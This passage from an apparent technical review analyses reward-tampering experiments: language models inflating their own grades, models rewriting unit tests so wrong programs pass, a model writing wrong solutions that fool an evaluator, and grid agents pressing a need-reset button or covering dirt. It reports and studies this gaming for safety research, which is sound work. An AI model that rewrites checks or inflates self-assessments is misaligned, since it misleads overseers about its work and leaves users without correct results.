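A researcher who sets the task outcome by hand doesn't have to measure it. Yang and colleagues tested reward models this way on seven sets of maths problems. They replaced the correct final answer in a solution with a wrong one, leaving the rest unchanged, and checked whether the reward fell. They also replaced wrong answers with correct ones and checked whether the reward rose. They used 100 pairs of solutions for each dataset and direction of replacement.

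| Reward model | Reward fell after a correct answer became wrong | Reward rose after a wrong answer became correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.0% | 63.7% |
| GoalRM | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| InfoRM | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| CausalRM | 86.1% | 86.6% |

CausalRM, the paper's own design, separates relevant from irrelevant features and bases the reward only on the relevant ones. Testing in both directions rules out the simpler explanation that CausalRM merely penalises solutions whose final answer doesn't match the working. A reward model that did so would pass when a correct answer became wrong but fail when a wrong answer became correct, because the wrong working would no longer match the answer.

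A score of 100% may be unrealistic for a noisy reward process. Assuming independent errors, dirtying a clean floor in front of the robot's uncovered camera changes the reading from "clean" to "dirty" with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, compared with 0 when the lens is covered.

A low score can be a sign of trouble in training. When Yang and colleagues trained a language model using InfoRM, its average accuracy on two maths benchmarks fell from 66.9% to 48.0%. The trained model often produced incomplete solutions without a final answer in the required format. One might expect this if the reward model gave little weight to the final answer, but the experiment doesn't establish that as the cause.

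The swap tests check whether the reward responds when the task outcome changes. The definition of tampering requires the opposite check, whether the reward stays the same when the outcome is unchanged. Yang and colleagues also grouped correct solutions by length and compared the average reward of each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.14 for a version that didn't separate the features. Both checks are necessary because a constant reward would pass the length test perfectly.

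*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) combines the same two checks for language models' responses. It divides changes to the input into those that should affect the response and those that shouldn't, and shows that which model ranks best can depend on how many false alarms the tester will accept.

### How many runs the test needs

Even with a trustworthy instrument, finding no difference in outcomes isn't evidence that they are the same. Suppose the robot idles for 20 days and covers its lens for another 20. The difference in reward will be obvious, because covering the lens earns a reward every day and idling earns one on only about five days. An ordinary significance test will probably find no difference between the floors. But if covering the lens lowered the chance of a clean floor from 0.2 to 0.1, a test with so few days would miss the difference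 more than 80% of the time.

The unchanged-outcome condition requires an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the outcomes differ by at least some margin. For the robot, the researcher estimates the difference between the two rates of clean floors and calculates its 90% confidence interval. With a margin of 0.05, the rates count as equivalent if the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. This keeps the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to about 5%.

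If both rates are really p = 0.2, the number of runs needed per action for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,100.

The number 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate and 1.282 from the 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 27,000 runs per action. If the researcher uses an uncovered camera with the usual error rates instead of inspecting the floors, a margin of 0.05 requires about 1,900 runs per action. A φ with more possible values can require many more runs, because the test has to compare the whole distribution.

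Showing that the outcomes are nearly identical takes more than a thousand runs, but a wider margin is sometimes enough to show that the reward rule has changed. About 30 runs per action can establish that the clean rates differ by less than 0.3. By the total-variation bound, a fixed rule could then change the expected reward by no more than 0.3, but the reward rises by 0.73.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents two versions of its test, one for any change in behaviour and one that allows a chosen tolerance. Both raise an alarm when they detect a change. No alarm may only mean that the test had too few samples, so allowing a tolerance doesn't by itself make the second version an equivalence test.

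The 1,100 runs must also be independent. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) treats all repeated samples from one test item as a single outcome, because counting them separately would overstate the evidence. Similarly, a thousand photographs of one day's floor count as one run. If dirt remains from one day to the next, separate days aren't fully independent either, so the researcher should reset the floor between runs or use more runs.

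The researcher needs far fewer runs if the simulator can replay a day with the same random numbers. The researcher replays each idle day with the lens covered and checks whether the floor ends up different. If the floor never differs in 59 randomly chosen days, the researcher can be 95% confident that covering the lens changes the outcome on fewer than 5% of days, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. The two rates of clean floors then differ by less than 0.05.

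## Experiments that give agents access to their reward signal

Researchers can give an agent control over its own reward while keeping a record of the true task outcome that the agent can't change. Comparing the reward with this record shows whether the agent gained reward while the task outcome stayed the same, as the definition of tampering requires. Most such experiments use small language models or agents in simulated grids.

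### Models that grade their own answers

Africa and Ting analyse a self-grading setup in which a language model's reward is the grade, between 0 and 1, that it gives its own answer. If the model writes a summary of quality 0.2 and grades it 1 instead of 0.2, the inflated grade exactly meets the definition of reward tampering, with the quality of the answer as φ. It also meets the stricter condition that the outcome be the same in every case, since the summary is the same whichever grade the model gives.

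Africa and Ting prove that such an agent earns the most by manipulating its reward at every step. Their dominance lemma assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that:

1. some manipulating action earns an expected reward of 1, whatever state results;
2. honest actions earn at most r_task on average, where r_task is less than 1;
3. the manipulating action is available in every state.

Let γ be the agent's discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step the agent has to wait for it. Manipulating at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is the most any policy can earn. An honest action followed by the best possible future earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulating is therefore better by at least

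1/(1 − γ) − [r_task + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r_task.

If honest summaries earn at most 0.2, the agent gives up at least 0.8 in reward each time it writes one. If honest answers can earn nearly 1, the guaranteed advantage of tampering almost disappears. The lemma describes the best policy, which training may not find. It also doesn't imply that the answers will get worse. A good summary and a nonsensical one both earn 1 if the model grades them 1, so the agent gains nothing by choosing one over the other, just as the household robot gains nothing by tidying before it covers the lens.

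Africa and Ting trained two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

The experiment compared three conditions. Under Control, the reward was the true score. Under Honest, the model also graded itself, but its grade didn't affect the reward. Under Selfgrade, the grade was the reward. The Honest and Selfgrade models received the same prompts, so any extra grade inflation under Selfgrade comes from using the grade as the reward.

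On summarization, Llama's reward under Selfgrade reached about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation (mean grade minus mean accuracy) was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest, so more than half of it was present even when grades did not affect the reward. The inflated grades under Honest are not tampering, because accurate grades would have produced the same reward.

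For any one answer, raising the grade leaves the outcome fixed. But the outcomes of the two training runs differ, since the Selfgrade model's summaries scored 0.15 lower than the Control model's. The excess reward handles this difference. If the intended reading gives each summary its true score, the 0.75 difference in mean reward splits into

0.95 − 0.20 = (0.05 − 0.20) + (0.95 − 0.05) = −0.15 + 0.90.

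The worse summaries should have lowered the reward by 0.15, and self-grading added 0.90.

A model can also inflate its grades while still doing the task. Under Selfgrade, Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right. Inflation was about 0.20 on film reviews, much lower than on summaries, and Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make manipulation more attractive. They caution that they tested only two fairly small models and one simple kind of manipulation. ROUGE is also a rough measure of a summary's quality, so the ROUGE scores of 0.05 and 0.20 are better for comparing the conditions than for judging the summaries.

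### A button that resets an agent's needs

An agent that grades itself can give itself the maximum reward at every step. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) instead tested a reward that tampering can raise only up to a fixed total. The agents moved through small simulated rooms from a collection called MiniGrid. In the DoorKey task, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal at step t gives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/640, and failing gives 0.

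Metoyer added a reward for satisfying the agent's needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows slightly at every step, and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The drive D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent's extra reward is the decrease in D, which is negative if D rises.

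In some runs, Metoyer also gave the agent a button, an action that sets all three needs to zero and does nothing else. Suppose an agent stands still for a whole episode and its needs grow by 1/160 per step. All three needs reach 1, the drive ends at 3, and the extra rewards add up to 0.75 − 3 = −2.25. If the agent instead presses the button on the last step, the drive ends at 0 and the extra rewards add up to 0.75. The agent fails the task either way, so pressing the button is tampering relative to standing still.

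Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in four settings with 20 runs each. A run counted as solving the task if the agent's average success rate near the end of training was at least 90%. Agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. They solved a second task, KeyCorridor, in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

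### Why solving the task still paid more

The agents gave up reward by failing the task. The extra rewards over an episode of T steps add up to

(D_0 − D_1) + (D_1 − D_2) + … + (D_(T−1) − D_T) = D_0 − D_T ≤ 0.75.

All the drives in between cancel, so pressing the button repeatedly can't raise the total above 0.75. Metoyer proves that the same limit holds when the agent discounts later rewards. An agent that fails the task receives no task reward, so 0.75 is the most it can earn in an episode.

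Metoyer then searched for solutions with higher reward on 200 layouts of each task. With the button available, the best DoorKey solutions found used one or two presses and earned at least 1.46 on every layout, while the trained agents earned about 0.7 on the same layouts. The dominance lemma doesn't apply here because a press yields little reward until the needs have grown again.

The agents' behaviour stayed close to random. They pressed the button on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, compared with 14% for an agent that picks among its seven actions at random. They picked up the key in most episodes (73% to 92%, depending on the setting) but rarely went on to open the door (14% to 17%). Metoyer concludes that the algorithm failed to learn the task, which is a safer description than saying it learned to tamper.

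One possible explanation, which Metoyer did not test, is that a nearly random agent presses the button often enough to keep its needs low. It then already collects most of the 0.75, and it reaches the goal too rarely to learn from the much larger reward there. In one setting, 11 of 20 runs solved DoorKey when agents trained on the task reward alone. All 20 runs solved it when the needs were added, but only 1 did when the button was added as well.

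Metoyer also charged agents for each press in this setting.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops pressing the button once the penalty for pressing exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer predicted that agents with a penalty of 0.1 would still keep pressing and mostly fail, but all 20 runs solved the task, though more slowly than without a button. No run used a penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, so it is unclear how high the penalty has to be.

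A penalty for pressing the button changes the agent's incentive to press it but not what the button does. Under the any-change version of the definition, a press with a penalty of 0.1 is still tampering if it changes the total reward. Under the higher-average version, it is tampering only if it gains the agent more than 0.1 before the penalty.

These results come from one algorithm on two small tasks, and Metoyer checked the 200 layouts only after the experiments had finished. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of training and reports that 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed.

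### A reward chosen by search

Metoyer designed the needs by hand, so a better choice of needs might have resisted the button. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) instead used an automated search to choose the reward. Each candidate reward had four needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. The search adjusted each need's weight, how far an event reduced it, and how fast it grew back. It favoured rewards that helped agents learn two tasks, neither of which had a button.

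Metoyer then trained agents on DoorKey with the selected reward. Their success rate, averaged over all of training, was 0.829 without the button and 0.136 with it, and the number of solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. In separate runs, agents trained on the task reward alone averaged 0.286.

The button raised the agents' average reward from needs only slightly, from 0.592 to 0.637 per episode out of a possible 0.640, while they lost most of their task performance. The search could not favour rewards that resisted the button because it never tested candidates with one. Metoyer tested only one selected reward against the button, on one task and with no penalty for pressing, so other rewards might resist it better.

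### Judging an action and judging a policy

In these experiments, a single act of tampering leaves the task outcome unchanged, but training with the opportunity to tamper often produces a policy that does the task badly. Under the definition, the action can therefore count as tampering even when the policy does not. Pressing the button is tampering relative to standing still. But when a policy trained with the button is compared to a reference policy trained without it, the task outcomes differ, so the unchanged-outcome condition fails.

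Agents trained without the button earned as much, or nearly as much, from their needs as agents trained with it, and usually earned the task reward too. The policy trained with the button does worse on both received and intended reward, so this comparison does not show hackability, which requires one policy to earn more received reward but less intended reward than the other.

A more useful reference is the same trained policy with only the tampering removed. For the self-grading model, this reference keeps every answer but replaces its grade with an honest one. Accuracy is 0.05 under both policies, but the mean reward is 0.95 under the trained policy and 0.05 under the reference, so the trained policy counts as tampering.

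Disconnecting the button to remove the tampering might also change how the agents move, because they can observe their own needs. A researcher could instead replay an agent's recorded moves and replace each button press with an action that does nothing. The agent would still reach the same place at the same time, so any difference in reward would come from the presses.

The self-grading policy can also be compared with the model before training. Africa and Ting describe accuracy under Selfgrade as stagnating, which suggests that it stayed near its starting level. In this comparison, the self-grading policy may therefore come close to meeting both conditions, even though it clearly fails the unchanged-outcome condition when compared with the Control model.

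Comparing policies trained with and without access to the reward is still useful because it measures how much that access damaged learning. But the intervention is on the training setup instead of the agent's action. As with the household robot that learns to stop cleaning, the damage results from the tampering and shouldn't excuse it.

### Language models that can edit their tests

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied the same problem in programming. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. In one condition, the models could also rewrite the tests, although no prompt suggested it.

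At first, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own programs failed. They then tried for a time to solve the problems, with little success, before going back to rewriting the tests so that any program would pass. Wu and Tang saw this pattern in both models across five random seeds. The early rewrites usually earned no extra reward, so most would not count as tampering relative to submitting the same program with the original tests. The later rewrites would count as tampering whenever the program was wrong.

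| Model | Trained with access to the tests? | Rewrote tests when allowed | Solved LeetCode problems without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | no | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Wu and Tang measured task success on the first attempt, when the models couldn't access the tests. This prevents rewritten tests from inflating the score, but the last two columns therefore describe different situations. The success rates show how well a model solves problems when it can't cheat, while the unchanged-outcome condition requires knowing how many of its programs were correct when it did cheat. Running the original tests on every program submitted with rewritten ones could provide that number.

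The models kept some of their ability to program. On HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, Phi-4-mini solved 57.3% after training with access and 68.2% after training without it.

The models seem to have stopped working on the problems because they too rarely earned reward by solving them honestly. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to rewriting tests, though Llama did. Limiting how many correct programs counted towards each training update made both models return to rewriting tests sooner. These results fit the dominance lemma, in which the advantage of manipulation grows as r_task falls.

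As with the button, a penalty helped. Wu and Tang reduced the training reward when a model's internal activations resembled those for sentences about taking shortcuts. The best version of the penalty cut test rewriting to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and 15.1% for Llama, and raised LeetCode success to 12.0% and 5.1%, respectively. Wu and Tang deliberately gave the models access to the tests, and they acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally a simpler protection.

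*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a test environment that records both the received reward and the true reward for each output. A language model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can alter the files that state and check the problem. The received reward depends on the check the model can alter, while the true reward depends on the original problem. The paper counts an output as reward hacking if the received reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Such an output is tampering relative to submitting the same wrong answer with the files intact, if the original check would have rejected that answer.

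A language model can also gain undeserved reward without access to the code that scores it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward according to how a second model, the evaluator, answered questions about its solutions. Late in training, accuracy fell sharply while reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Outcomes changed during training. But if φ records only whether a solution is correct, all wrong solutions to a problem have the same outcome, so submitting a persuasive one instead of an unpersuasive one is tampering. If φ also records the features that the evaluator responds to by design, the same choice may only be gaming. Showing the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts was enough to prevent the fall in accuracy.

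### Hidden scores in simulated grids

In simulated grids, researchers can record task success separately from the reward the agent sees. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a world much like the household robot's. A robot in a five-by-five grid can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its reward comes from a sensor counting the squares that don't look dirty. The true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

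The count starts at 20 and can reach 24. An agent trained on the sensor's reward ended with a count of 23 and no deliveries. If φ is the number of deliveries, this whole policy is tampering relative to standing still, since it raises the count without making any deliveries. The action and the policy are both tampering here because standing still also produces no deliveries.

Osei also proves that the rise in the sensor's count equals the number of deliveries plus the number of pieces of dirt that the robot covers or picks up without delivering. If only deliveries should raise the count, the other pieces are the excess reward. Osei says the equation held for both trained agents, but the numbers for the first are inconsistent. Its final count of 23 is a rise of three, but Osei lists a rise of two when checking the equation.

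A second agent, which was penalized for covering dirt or failing to deliver it, also reached a count of 23. It covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. It had trained for longer and on demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty alone may not explain the improvement. Osei trained the agents on a single layout and does not claim that the results carry over to other layouts.

Some exploits worsen the task outcome each time the agent uses them. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a grid where the agent should move a box upwards, but a square at the bottom gives a false reward of 5. The moves that collect this reward push the box down. If φ records the box's height, such a move changes the outcome relative to standing still, so it doesn't meet the definition even though the reward is false.

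Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the original *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text for language models. In one gridworld, the agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make every tomato appear watered. The observed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, while the hidden reward is based on those that really are. They tested four models without training them on the task.

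| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

The two GPT models had similar hidden rewards, but GPT-5-mini's observed reward was 2.54 higher. This looks like a changed reward with nearly unchanged outcomes, but it only compares averages from two different models. To apply the definition, one would compare each model's behaviour with the same behaviour without the bucket, and check how often each number of tomatoes was actually watered. The prompts didn't mention the goal or the reward, so a model might have used the bucket by accident, but this wouldn't affect whether its behaviour counts as reward tampering under the definition.

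Çağatan and Zhao also trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the grids, not including the tomato grid. In the boat race, the trained models stepped back and forth on one arrow tile, and the two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 with a hidden reward near zero. These models learned to exploit a badly specified reward, but they didn't have the tomato grid's bucket, which would have let them falsify it.
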